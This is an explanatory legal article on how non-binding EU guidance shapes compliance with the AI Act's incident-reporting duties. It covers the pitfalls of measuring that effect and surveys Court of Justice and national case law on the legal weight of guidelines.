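# How much non-binding guidance steers compliance with AI rules

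## Non-binding guidance and how to measure its effect

Non-binding guidance consists of the guidelines, codes of practice, templates and recommendations that public authorities publish to explain binding rules. Lawyers call these texts soft law, as opposed to the hard law of statutes and regulations. No one has a legal duty to follow them, but companies read them because a binding rule is often too short to settle a particular case. The EU's AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, has a good deal of soft law around it. Some of it covers when a company must tell the authorities that its AI has done harm, which the Act itself addresses only briefly.

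Suppose a company sells software for ranking job applicants, and a customer complains that it has been putting almost everyone over fifty at the bottom of the list. Under the Act the company is the provider, roughly whoever develops a system and markets it under its own name. Providers of such systems must report any "serious incident", which includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The binding text is not detailed enough to settle whether a skewed ranking counts before a court has found discrimination, or whether the software led to the harm if a human recruiter made each decision. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has drafted guidance with definitions and examples, but the company is free to disregard it. How much such guidance changes what the company does next is a factual question that is hard to answer.

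### Binding acts and soft law

Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists five kinds of act. A regulation is binding in full and applies directly in every member state. A directive binds member states to a result but leaves them the choice of means. A decision binds its addressees. Recommendations and opinions "have no binding force". The EU Court of Justice, as quoted in *EU soft law and the legal value of non-legislative documents* (Godfrey, 2023), says a recommendation gives the institutions "a power to exhort and to persuade".

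Most soft law, including guidelines, notices, communications and codes of conduct, developed outside the treaty's list. Florin Coman-Kund and Corina Andone, in a chapter of *Lawmaking in Multi-level Settings* (2019, edited by Popelier, Xanthaki and colleagues), estimate that soft law makes up more than a tenth of current EU law. They also distinguish its legal effects, such as binding the institution that issued it, from its practical effects, such as leading a government to change its policy. If a company rewrites its incident procedure after reading a guideline, that is a practical effect, and it can occur even when the guideline has no legal effect on the company.

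Around the AI Act the main kinds are these:

- Guidelines, which the Commission issues to explain the Act's terms and scope. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists those on prohibited practices and on the definition of an AI system; another set helps companies work out whether they are the provider of a general-purpose model.
- The Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted for providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers may sign it and use it to show that they comply with the Act.
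- Templates, standard forms that the Commission publishes so that companies supply the same information in the same order. One is a form for reporting serious incidents.
- Drafts of any of these, which the Commission puts out for comment before adopting a final version. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, described two in July 2026, on the classification of high-risk systems and on transparency.
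- Advice from national authorities, which may help companies apply the Act, smaller ones in particular.

Declining to follow a text on this list is lawful, but it can create extra work. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable models to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" if they follow neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard.

Lawmakers also replace binding rules with guidance. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plans that providers of high-risk systems use to monitor their products after sale. The amending act of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the AI Omnibus, replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, both due by 2 September 2027. Its preamble cites flexibility for providers as a reason. It also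 describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect", because following one does not create a presumption of compliance.

### The two reporting duties

Article 3(49) of the Act, the definition behind the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), treats an incident or malfunction involving an AI system as serious if it causes, even indirectly, one of four kinds of harm:

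- someone's death or serious damage to their health;
- serious disruption to critical infrastructure that cannot be reversed;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or to the environment.

The definition excludes near misses, which are events that could have caused such harm but did not. Yet *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a work on incidents with AI agents, points out that people can learn a good deal from near misses.

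Two separate duties depend on this definition. One concerns general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are highly capable models on which the Act places extra duties. The other concerns high-risk AI systems, which are either meant for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring or credit, or serve as safety components of the regulated products in Annex I.

| | Article 55(1)(c) | Article 73 |
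| --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| To whom | The AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, and national authorities as appropriate | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for systems under its supervision |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | 15 days from awareness; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
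| Date of application | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |

Article 55 belongs to Chapter V, which has applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to fine these providers only since 2 August 2026, according to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

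Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX. Pustozerova and colleagues read the text the same way. The date is easy to get wrong because the Commission described the postponement more broadly in late July 2026, announcing that "the rules on high-risk AI systems" had been postponed to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

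In practice, the reporting duty may cover few systems for another year, so there will probably be few Article 73 reports to learn from in 2026. Most of Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is postponed along with the rest of Section 1 of Chapter III. The amended Article 111(2) also adds a grace period. The Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new dates only if its design changes significantly after them, though systems for public authorities have until August 2030. Read literally, that would exempt the hiring software in the example as long as its maker doesn't significantly change the design. It is unclear how authorities will reconcile these provisions with a reporting duty that already applies.

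The guidance has also been delayed. The European Commission had to issue guidance on this duty by 2 August 2025, according to its *Article 73* page, which reproduces the amended article. It published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins noted that the draft does not cover Article 55(1)(c). For general-purpose models, the nearest equivalent is the Code of Practice.

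### Policies, detection, reports and harm

Guidance on incidents could change four things in a company: what it writes in its policies, what it monitors and therefore detects, which detected events it reports, and how much harm occurs. Harm could fall if the company repairs faults it would otherwise have missed. But a change in one of these need not lead to a change in the next. The hiring company might copy the official definition into a faultless incident policy but never compare rejection rates by age, and then it would have nothing to report except what customers happen to notice.

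The Act also separates detecting incidents from reporting them. Providers under Article 55(1)(c) must "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents, so looking for them is part of the duty. Under Article 73, the time limit starts when the provider or, where applicable, the company using the system becomes aware of the incident, while the duty to monitor is separate, in Article 72. Awareness depends heavily on records. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that the Act's logging rules prescribe no specific fields for an agent's tool calls or memory writes, and that the six-month minimum storage period may run out before anyone recognises an attack that built up slowly. Those rules are in the postponed part of Chapter III, so the duty to report has started well before the duty to keep the logs that would often reveal an incident.

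All of this makes a bare count of reports hard to interpret. Leaving aside reports of events that turn out not to qualify, the count is a product:

reports = serious incidents × share detected × share of detected incidents reported

A rise in incident reports after new guidance can have several causes. Suppose there are 100 serious incidents in year one, and companies detect 40% of them and report half of those, which makes 20 reports. In year two, after the guidance, there are 30 reports. Any of three changes could produce that increase on its own: incidents rose to 150, detection rose to 60%, or companies reported three quarters of what they detected instead of half. Each calls for a quite different response from a regulator. An unchanged count can also mislead. If incidents fall by a third while detection rises from 40% to 60%, there are still 20 reports, and the count reveals neither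 improvement.

Separating the factors requires information from outside the reports. An inspector can search a company's logs and complaints for events it detected but didn't report. To assess detection itself, a researcher needs an independent measure of harm, such as court cases, patient records or the OECD's incident monitor. That monitor draws on news coverage, so its total also depends on journalists' interest in AI.

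### The counterfactual

Even a good measure of compliance doesn't show how much of it the guidance caused. The effect of guidance is the difference between actual compliance and what compliance would have been without the guidance, called the counterfactual. Researchers can't observe the counterfactual, so they estimate it, usually from a group of similar companies to which the guidance did not apply.

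The following figures are again invented. A regulator publishes a guideline in which it asks large firms to give customers a channel for reporting harm. The guideline does not cover smaller firms in the same trade.

| Share of firms with a reporting channel | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms covered by the guideline | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| Similar firms outside it | 40% | 60% | +20 points |

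Suppose compliance rises from 40% to 70% among firms covered by a guideline, and from 40% to 60% among similar firms with no guideline to follow. A press release could truthfully report the 30-point rise, but the guideline accounts for at most 10 of those points, because compliance rose by 20 points among the firms without it. Economists call this calculation, (70 − 40) − (60 − 40) = 10, difference-in-differences.

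The guideline's effect is "at most" 10 points because that figure includes anything else that raised only the covered firms' figures, such as a round of inspections confined to large companies. The calculation also assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the guideline. Researchers usually check this against earlier years, since if large firms were already pulling ahead, part of the 10 points is just the old trend. The true effect could also be higher than 10 points, because smaller firms may have read and copied the guideline, which would put some of its effect in the comparison group.

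If each of the four percentages came from a separate random sample of 50 firms, the margin of error on the 10 points would be about 27 points either way, so the result would be compatible with no effect. With 500 firms per sample, the margin would shrink to about 8.5 points, but no market has hundreds of providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission also reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, which leaves few non-signatories for comparison. Companies that refuse to sign probably differ from the signatories in other ways too.

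A confounder is an outside cause whose effect gets mixed up with the effect of guidance. The usual one is a new law, because regulators tend to publish guidance just as the binding rule starts to apply. The Code of Practice, for example, came out in July 2025, within weeks of Article 55 taking effect, so a before-and-after comparison across that summer measures the combined effect of both. Drafts also make it harder to choose a starting point for the comparison, because companies may begin to adapt months before the final text exists.

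The effect of a fine can also be mistaken for the effect of guidance. When an authority penalises one company, its competitors may change their practices within weeks, and the change may be attributed to a guideline that happens to be a few months old. The threat of a fine may be enough to change conduct. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of the most advanced models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Scandals put pressure on companies through customers, journalists and boards, and they often prompt the guidance as well as the change in conduct. If a fine or a scandal affects both groups equally, difference-in-differences removes its effect. More often it mainly affects large, well-known companies, which also tend to be the ones that guidance covers.

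A shared software supplier is the easiest confounder to overlook. If 200 companies buy their incident-logging tool from the same vendor, and the vendor adds a reporting form, all 200 will appear to comply even though only the vendor made a decision. If the vendor acted because of the guideline, the effect is real, but it rests on a single choice, and the researcher has far fewer than 200 independent observations. The vendor also sells to small firms in the comparison group, which is meant to show what happens without the guideline, so the form appears there too.

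## What the EU Court of Justice says guidelines can do

Guidance affects companies partly through the courts. A lawyer who advises a client to follow a non-binding guideline is usually predicting what an authority or a judge would do if the client ignored it. The EU Court of Justice has ruled on such guidelines for decades. Under its rulings, their effect differs for the authority that wrote them, other authorities, national judges and companies.

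Cases reach the Court of Justice mainly through two procedures. In an action for annulment, under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a government or a company asks the EU courts to strike down an EU act. These cases usually start in the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, and the loser can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. In a preliminary reference, under Article 267, a national judge suspends a case and asks the Court of Justice what EU law means or whether an EU act is valid. The national judge then uses the answer to decide the case.

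### National judges must take guidance into account

Salvatore Grimaldi was an Italian who had worked in Belgium between 1953 and 1980. He had Dupuytren's disease, a hand condition, supposedly from the vibrations of a pneumatic drill. In 1983 he asked the Belgian Occupational Diseases Fund to recognise it as an occupational disease, but the Fund refused because it was not on the Belgian list. An expert report for the Brussels labour tribunal concluded that it could count as a disorder of the tissue around the tendons, which was on a European list. The Commission had recommended in 1962 that member states adopt that list, but Belgium had still not done so more than twenty-five years later.

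The tribunal asked whether the European list had direct effect, meaning whether Grimaldi could rely on it in court. In *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that he could not. The Court first checked that the text really was a recommendation, since the label an institution chooses can't change the nature of an act. It found that the text was a recommendation and so gave individuals no rights they could rely on in court. The long delay did not change this.

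The Court then went further than the question required and held that recommendations have some legal effect, because national courts "are bound to take them into consideration" when they decide disputes. The duty applies particularly when a recommendation helps to interpret national rules that implement it, or when it supplements binding EU provisions, as AI Act guidance does. *Grimaldi* concerned recommendations, but lawyers generally read the duty as covering guidelines too.

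Suppose a rejected applicant sues the company that makes the hiring software. She can't win merely by proving that the company ignored a Commission guideline, because the guideline gives her no right. But her lawyer can cite it, and the judge must consider it when interpreting the Act. In *Grimaldi*, the Court neither obliged judges to follow the text nor set out how they should justify rejecting it. How often judges engage with EU guidance in practice is an empirical question.

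### The Commission limits its own discretion

In October 1998 the Commission fined a group of companies for running a cartel in district heating pipes. It calculated the fines using guidelines it had published earlier that year, after the infringements. Several companies objected that the new method punished them retroactively. They also invoked legitimate expectations, the principle that protects someone who has relied on a clear assurance from an authority.

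*Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, contains the rule that later companies have relied on, although the companies that brought the case lost. When an institution publishes guidelines and announces that it will apply them from then on, it "imposes a limit on the exercise of its discretion". If it departs from them, it may breach general principles of law such as equal treatment or the protection of legitimate expectations. Lawyers call this the self-binding effect.

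The Commission can still depart from its own guidelines. In *JCB Service*, a 2006 case that Competition Policy International quotes, the Court described the same fining guidelines as "rules of practice" which the administration need not always observe. To depart from them in an individual case, the Commission must give reasons compatible with equal treatment. Point 37 of its later fining guidelines, of 2006, allows it to depart from the standard method if the particularities of a case or the need for deterrence justify it. According to Mondaq's *EU Commission must provide adequate statement of reasons*, it must then explain how it determined the gravity and duration of the infringement and what weight it gave each factor.

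The pipe makers' arguments failed for reasons that would also matter to an AI company. Traders can't expect the Commission to keep fines at their past level, because it must be free to raise them when competition policy requires. Even under the Leniency Notice, cartel members that cooperated could rely only on a percentage reduction in their fines, not on a particular method of calculation or final sum. The Court accepted that fining guidelines count in principle as "law" under Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids retroactive punishment. But it held that the companies could reasonably have foreseen the change, since professional traders should take special care to assess their legal risks, with a lawyer's help if necessary.

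How much a company gains from the self-binding effect depends on the kind of guideline. The guidelines in *Dansk Rørindustri* concerned the size of fines, on which the Commission has wide discretion. Much of the Commission's guidance on the AI Act explains what terms in the Act mean, such as "AI system" or "provider". The Court has the final say on those meanings, so the Commission has far less discretion for a guideline to limit. A company that relied on such a guideline could still plead equal treatment and legitimate expectations, but those arguments would probably do more to reduce a fine than to overturn a finding that the company broke the law.

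### Other authorities remain free

The self-binding effect of guidelines covers only the institution that published them. SNCF, the French state railway, and the online travel company Expedia had set up a joint venture to expand online train ticket sales. In 2009 the French competition authority fined SNCF €5 million and Expedia €500,000 for it, according to Mondaq's *French Supreme Court confirms the ability of NCAs to take action*. Expedia relied on the Commission's "de minimis" notice, which describes agreements too small to restrict competition appreciably. The notice set market share thresholds of 10% for agreements between competitors and 15% for those between firms at different levels of a supply chain.

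France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, asked whether EU law stopped a national authority from punishing an agreement below those thresholds. In December 2012 the Court of Justice replied that it did not, provided that the agreement appreciably restricted competition (published in a law journal as *Expedia*, 2013). The law firm MLGTS explains that the notice limits only the Commission's discretion. A commentary in Competition Policy International highlights the Court's observation that the notice contained no declaration by national authorities that they would abide by it. A guideline that they had formally agreed to follow might therefore have more effect on them. The Cour de cassation's *Arrêt no 423 FS-P+B* (2013) rejected Expedia's appeal in April 2013.

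Keeping its market share below 10% therefore protected a company from the Commission but not from the French competition authority. The AI Act creates a similar situation, because national market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems. The hiring-software company could follow a Commission guideline on incidents exactly and still face a national authority that reads the Act more strictly. The company could then argue in court that the Commission's reading is better.

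*Kotnik* concerned guidance that left governments little practical choice. In 2013 several Slovenian banks were short of capital, and the state needed the Commission's approval under the state aid rules to rescue them. The Commission had announced in its Banking Communication that it would normally approve such aid only after losses had been borne by shareholders and subordinated creditors, who rank behind other creditors if a bank fails. Slovenia's central bank wrote off both groups' claims, and the Slovenian Constitutional Court received several applications to review the law behind the write-off.

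That court asked whether the Communication bound Slovenia, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (2016) held that it did not. The Commission had used the Communication to limit its own decisions about aid. A government could still propose aid that failed the criteria, and the Commission could approve it in exceptional circumstances. Slovenia was therefore legally free to spare the investors, but its banks needed money quickly, and following the Communication was the surest way to get approval. A researcher could accurately record this as compliance with soft law, but much of the pressure came from the Commission's binding power to block the aid.

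In *Polska Telefonia Cyfrowa* (C-410/09, 2011), the non-binding status of guidelines worked against a company. Poland's telecoms regulator had found that the mobile operator Polska Telefonia Cyfrowa had significant market power and imposed obligations on it. Its decision cited the Commission's 2002 guidelines on market analysis, which the EU's Official Journal had not published in Polish. The operator argued that the regulator could not use an untranslated text against it. The Court had accepted that argument for a binding regulation in *Skoma-Lux* (2007), but rejected it here because the guidelines themselves placed no obligations on companies.

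The Commission has released AI Act guidance in English before other language versions existed. Under the reasoning in the Polish case, a company in Warsaw can't object to its regulator consulting the English text, so in practice the company also needs someone who can read it.

### Who can challenge guidance

A company that thinks a guideline misstates the law may want a court to annul it before any regulator relies on it. The Court of Justice ruled out the most direct way to do this in a dispute about online gambling. In July 2014 the Commission recommended that member states adopt principles to protect players and minors. Belgium asked the General Court to annul the recommendation, calling it a "hidden directive" that encroached on national powers. It pointed out that national judges would have to take the text into consideration under *Grimaldi*, and that parts of the Dutch and German versions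 used mandatory language.

The General Court dismissed the action as inadmissible in 2015. Belgium appealed, and Advocate General Michal Bobek (2017), in *Belgium v Commission*, advised the Court of Justice to let the action proceed. An advocate general is a member of the Court who gives the judges a reasoned, non-binding opinion before they rule. Bobek argued that soft law had multiplied and that some of it has significant legal effects that a simple division into binding and non-binding acts does not capture. He proposed that courts should review a text if it "can reasonably be seen as setting rules of behaviour".

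He drew on the gambling recommendation, which even specified how many clicks a visitor should need to find particular information on a gambling website. It also invited governments to notify the Commission of their measures by January 2016 and scheduled the Commission's own evaluation for January 2017. In an accompanying memorandum, the Commission described a recommendation as a way "to send a clear message" about the action it expected. It added that it could adopt one immediately, whereas legislation would have to pass through the Council and the Parliament.

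In *Belgium v Commission* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union did not follow its Advocate General's advice. It held that Article 263 expressly excludes recommendations from review, even when the Commission is alleged to have exceeded its powers. The Court left one exception, for a text that "by reason of its content, does not constitute a genuine recommendation". To decide whether a text has binding effects, a court looks at its substance, including its wording, content and purpose, as well as its context and its author's powers. The Court found the Commission's gambling recommendation genuine because most of its wording was non-mandatory and it expressly preserved member states' right to regulate gambling. Stricter wording in two language versions could not override the rest.

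The judges pointed to preliminary references as the alternative. Under Article 267, a national court can ask the Court to rule on the validity of any act of the EU institutions. Two cases in 2021 showed that this can work for non-binding texts.

In *BT v Balgarska Narodna Banka* (C-501/18), a depositor sought compensation from the Bulgarian central bank after the collapse of Corporate Commercial Bank, whose customers had been unable to withdraw their money for months. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, had concluded in a recommendation that the Bulgarian authorities had broken the rules on deposit guarantees. The Court held that the national judge had to take the recommendation into consideration, and that the depositor could rely on it even though it was not addressed to her. But it also declared the recommendation partly invalid, because the agency had misread the directive on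 when deposits count as unavailable.

*Fédération bancaire française* (C-911/19) arose from the French banking supervisor's 2017 announcement that it would comply with the European Banking Authority's guidelines on how banks design and monitor retail products. The French banks' federation challenged the announcement before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice about the guidelines. The Court held that nobody could bring an annulment action against the guidelines because they had no binding effects, but that it could rule on their validity at a national court's request. It then found that the Authority had stayed within the powers its founding regulation gave it.

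### Meta, WhatsApp and the argument over indirect review

Meta tried the direct action again in June 2024, when it asked the General Court to annul an opinion of the European Data Protection Board, a body of national data protection authorities, and to award it compensation, according to the official notice, *Meta Platforms Ireland v EDPB* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024). The Board had adopted the opinion on 17 April 2024, and it covered when "consent or pay" models obtain valid consent. Meta was using such a model, offering Facebook and Instagram users a choice between accepting targeted advertising and paying a fee.

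In *Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd v European Data Protection Board* (2025), an order of 29 April 2025, the General Court of the European Union rejected Meta's case over the Board's opinion on "consent or pay" models. It found that the opinion was not an act open to challenge and that Meta's compensation claim was "manifestly lacking any foundation in law". Meta had pointed to phrases such as "should" and "should not", but the judges read those passages, in the light of the whole document, as a call for careful consideration and not as a condemnation of every such model. LexisNexis' *Meta appeals to CJEU against General Court order* (2025) reports that Meta appealed on 10 July 2025, in Case C-454/25 P. Meta accuses the General Court of "contradictory and insufficient reasoning", according to MLex's *Meta's appeal over 'consent or pay' rejection published by top EU Court* (2025).

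WhatsApp, another Meta company, had more success against the same Board in February 2026, but it was challenging a binding act. The Board had settled a dispute between national authorities about WhatsApp in a decision that the Irish regulator then had to apply. In *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that WhatsApp could challenge the Board's decision directly and sent the case back to the General Court. The lawyers Healy and Hunt (2026), in *Challenging European Data Protection Board decisions*, suggest that the Board's non-binding opinions might now be open to challenge too. That seems to go well beyond the ruling, because the decisive criterion, as De Bandt's *WhatsApp Ireland ruling in case C-97/23 P unlocks direct challenges* sets out, is still whether an EU body intended its act to have binding legal effects. Meta's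 action failed on that criterion.

In 2025, the General Court also annulled the Commission decisions that set supervisory fees for Meta and TikTok, but it provisionally kept the decisions' effects in place, according to a press release of the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in those decisions, although the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, required a delegated act, which is a binding general measure. By the same logic, the Commission can't use a guideline where a law requires a binding act, unless lawmakers drop the requirement, as they did for one template in the AI Omnibus.

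Critics see a gap in this case law. In *Meta v EDPB and what really needs to change in the GDPR*, the legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz calls the Board's guidance "quasi-legislation without accountability". He argues that national authorities often treat it as mandatory and companies adapt to it, yet nobody can challenge it directly in an EU court. He expects any indirect review to be "too little, too late". His article is a polemic and offers no data on how closely authorities follow the Board, but his point about access to the courts doesn't depend on such data. Bobek made a more measured version of that point eight years earlier.

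The reply is that the treaty expressly excludes recommendations from annulment actions, and judges can't remove that exclusion just because soft law has become more common. Indirect review also has real consequences, since the Court declared part of a non-binding recommendation invalid in the Bulgarian case. Direct review would also have a disadvantage for companies. An annulment action must be brought within about two months, and under a 1994 judgment, *TWD*, someone who clearly could have challenged an act directly but missed the deadline can't contest its validity later in a national court. A company that didn't challenge a guideline when it was published might then be unable to contest it years later, when an authority first used it against the company.

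The weakness of this reply is that a challenge can take years. The French banks contested guidelines issued in March 2016, and the judgment came in July 2021. They also had a national announcement to challenge. Providers of general-purpose AI models often won't have one, because the Commission supervises them directly rather than through a national authority. The first act such a provider can challenge may be a binding demand or a fine, so it may have to risk a penalty to find out whether a guideline is right. The critics therefore have a stronger case in that part of the AI Act than in banking.

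### A provider departs from a guideline

Suppose a company further trains an openly available general-purpose model. Training the original took 3 × 10²⁴ computing operations, and the company's modification takes 1.2 × 10²⁴, or 40% as many. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company generally becomes the provider of a model it modifies if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing power. The company believes it is not the provider, because the Act contains no such threshold for modifications and the modified model can do little that the original could not. It therefore writes no technical documentation and publishes no summary of its training data, both of which the Act requires of providers, and the Commission fines it €6 million.

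The company's best argument is that the guideline is not law. The Commission has to prove a breach of the Act, and crossing a threshold that appears only in a guideline is not in itself a breach. In *Dansk Rørindustri* the Court treated the regulation, not the guidelines, as the legal basis of the fine. The company can also argue that the threshold is based on a misreading of the Act. Article 277 of the treaty allows someone challenging a decision to argue that a general act underlying it is unlawful, and in any case the judges interpret the Act for themselves. If the Commission took no action against a competitor that used 45%, the company can plead equal treatment, but it will need evidence that the two cases were alike.

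The company can't rely on legitimate expectations, because the only assurance the Commission gave contradicted the company's position. Article 101 of the Act permits a fine only for an intentional or negligent infringement, and the company's knowledge of the guideline may count as evidence of either. A file recording why the company considered the guideline wrong, ideally with a letter to the AI Office, would be some evidence of good faith, but it is more likely to lower the fine than to remove it.

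The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response before deciding. The decision must explain why the company is a provider under the Act's own definition, which duties it breached, and how the gravity and duration of the breach led to a fine of €6 million. The guideline can shorten that explanation but can't replace it, so a decision that established only the 40% figure would be vulnerable to challenge.

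The company would then ask the General Court to annul the decision. If the judges agree with the Commission about who counts as a provider, the company loses under the Act. If they read the Act differently, they annul the decision, even though the Commission followed its own guideline. They can also cancel, reduce or increase the fine, because Article 101 gives the EU courts unlimited jurisdiction over its amount.

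Suppose instead that the modification used only 25%, and that the Commission fined the company even though it had followed the guideline and concluded that it was not a provider. The burden would then be on the Commission to explain why it departed from its published threshold and how that is compatible with its treatment of others. The Commission has some room to depart from the threshold, which is only indicative. But a court would expect specific reasons, and the company could plausibly claim a legitimate expectation.

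The difference between the 40% and 25% cases accounts for much of the legal incentive to comply with guidance. Nobody has to follow the threshold, but a company below it has an argument against the Commission that a company above it lacks. The incentive is weaker when a national authority imposes the fine, as it usually would for the hiring-software company, because after *Expedia* that authority can take a different view from the Commission. The company would then have to persuade a national judge, who must take the guideline into account and may ask the Court of Justice what the Act means.

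### Drafts

None of these judgments concerned a draft, so any answer about drafts is an inference from their reasoning. The self-binding effect arises when an institution adopts guidelines and announces that it will apply them from then on. In a consultation, the Commission instead announces that it may still change the text. This also makes it hard to base legitimate expectations on a draft, because the Court protects only reliance on precise and unconditional assurances. The duty of national judges in *Grimaldi* concerned recommendations that the Commission had adopted. A judge may find a draft as useful as a good commentary, but has no obligation to consider it.

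An action to annul a draft guideline would almost certainly fail. The Court held in *IBM v Commission* (1981) that a preparatory step in a procedure cannot be annulled, and a draft guideline is both preparatory and non-binding. If a national court asked whether a draft was valid, the Court of Justice would probably reply that there was not yet an act to review.

A draft can still matter as evidence. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the retroactivity argument failed because the companies could have foreseen a stricter policy, and a published draft makes a stricter policy easier to foresee. Suppose the Commission proposes in a draft that a certain kind of failure counts as a serious incident. A provider sees such failures, reports none, and later faces a fine. The provider could hardly claim to be surprised by the Commission's reading, and the Commission might cite the draft to show negligence. The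 provider could answer that it was reasonable to wait for a final text, particularly if other respondents to the consultation had contested the point.

In February 2025, just as the AI Act's first prohibitions began to apply, the Commission also published guidelines on prohibited practices whose content it had approved but not formally adopted. A company could argue that the Commission's approval was a clear enough assurance to rely on. The Commission could reply that it had openly withheld formal adoption. It would have the stronger argument on the wording of *Dansk Rørindustri*, which refers to adopting rules as well as publishing them.

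## How national courts and authorities use EU guidelines

National judges must consider EU guidance but may disagree with it, and national authorities have even more freedom. Researchers have measured how both use that freedom, mostly in competition law. National courts and authorities have played a much larger part in enforcing EU competition rules since May 2004, and the Commission expected its guidelines to help keep their decisions consistent.

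### How judges respond

Zlatina Georgieva (2017), in *Competition soft law in French and German courts*, searched case-law databases for judgments that mention the Commission's main competition guidelines. She found 84 between May 2004 and November 2015, 44 of them French and 40 German. She distinguishes four responses:

| Response | What the judge does | How common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit recognition | Discusses the guideline's content and agrees or disagrees with it | By far the most common |
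| Persuasion | Reaches the guideline's result without citing it | Two judgments, both French |
| Explicit rejection | Refuses to apply the guideline | A few, mainly on online sales |
| Neglect | Ignores an argument that a party based on the guideline | Far fewer than recognition |

Recognition here means that the judge treated the guideline as relevant, even while openly disagreeing with it. A high rate of recognition therefore does not mean that judges usually followed the guidelines.

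Judges most readily cited guidelines that restated settled law. When the hotel-booking platform HRS appealed against a decision of the German competition authority, the Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf, on its own initiative, cited a guideline paragraph listing what a company must show to prove that a restrictive agreement makes a market more efficient. The Commission had already established those requirements in binding decisions, so the court would probably have reached the same result without the guideline. Georgieva calls this a "shorthand reference". Such a reference shows that judges find guidelines convenient, but it is weak evidence that a guideline changed the outcome.

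In one judgment about a cheque-processing agreement between French banks, the Paris Court of Appeal cited one Commission guideline but ignored a passage in another that the banks had relied on. That passage could have taken the whole agreement outside competition law. Georgieva suspects that judges avoid a guideline when it would decide the case by itself, because a judgment must rest on binding law.

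Guidelines that contained a new rule had a more mixed reception. In 2010 the Commission added a paragraph 54 to its guidelines on agreements between suppliers and distributors. It let a manufacturer prevent its dealers from selling through marketplaces such as Amazon and eBay, a question on which there was no legislation or EU judgment. German courts disagreed about it:

- Two courts that heard a dispute over Casio cameras read the paragraph narrowly, as allowing quality requirements but not a total ban.
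- The Frankfurt District Court, in cases about Coty perfumes and Deuter rucksacks, held that it conflicted with binding law.
- The appeal court in the Deuter case endorsed the Commission's reasoning.

In 2016 the Paris Court of Appeal ruled that a blanket ban might well be unlawful. It relied on decisions by the French and German competition authorities that contradicted paragraph 54, which it did not mention. The Court of Justice settled much of the dispute in *Coty Germany* (C-230/16) in December 2017, when it allowed such bans for luxury goods. By then, the guideline had gone seven years without producing the consistency the Commission wanted.

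A rule's novelty can also protect a company that did not follow it. In 2014 the Paris Court of Appeal reduced a company's fine for restricting online sales. The French competition authority had argued that the Commission's guidelines should have made clear to the company how seriously the law treated its conduct, but the court considered the law uncertain. An authority that cites AI Act guidance as proof of negligence could face the same objection, since courts have hardly begun to interpret terms such as "serious incident".

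In a related paper, *Competition soft law in national courts* (2016), Georgieva compared 103 cases from France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The two samples probably overlap, so the totals can't be added together. The guidelines on supplier agreements accounted for 62% of all references and most of the endorsements. The Commission's paper on abuse of a dominant position accounted for only 8% of references, and judges rejected or neglected it more often than not. Georgieva attributes this difference to the EU regulation that backs the supplier guidelines and to the parts of the dominance paper that depart from the Court's case law.

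Research in other fields supports that explanation. *EU soft law in the member states* (Eliantonio, Korkea-aho and Ştefan, 2021) collects studies of competition, financial regulation, environmental protection and social policy, covering ten European countries and China. The contributors interviewed officials and judges and read judgments. One of them, Hofmann, argues that authorities and courts are more likely to consider soft law that interprets a binding act than soft law that stands alone. By this reasoning, courts will probably consider guidelines on the AI Act, at least where the guidelines stay close to its text.

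According to Clara van Dam's 2022 review of *EU soft law in the member states*, courts in nearly all the EU countries studied use soft law, mainly as an aid to interpretation. In some countries, judges have applied competition guidelines in the same way as binding law. They rarely explain what legal status they give a text, so it is hard to predict from one favourable judgment how the next judge will treat the same guideline. The book's contributors found a pragmatic attitude to soft law even in France, Germany and Italy, where legal culture gives great weight to formal sources of law. In Hungary, the role of EU soft law was still limited.

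### Officials who treat guidance as rules

In *EU Soft Law in the Hands of National Authorities*, Devine and Eliantonio applied Georgieva's categories to the UK competition authority. They found 41 decisions under the Competition Act between May 2004 and December 2017, when the UK was still in the EU. At least 26 cited one or more of five Commission texts, with 80 references in all. The authority openly accepted the text in 76 of these references, 40 of them together with case law. It silently agreed with the text in two and refused to follow it in the other two, both of which concerned the Commission's guidelines on fines.

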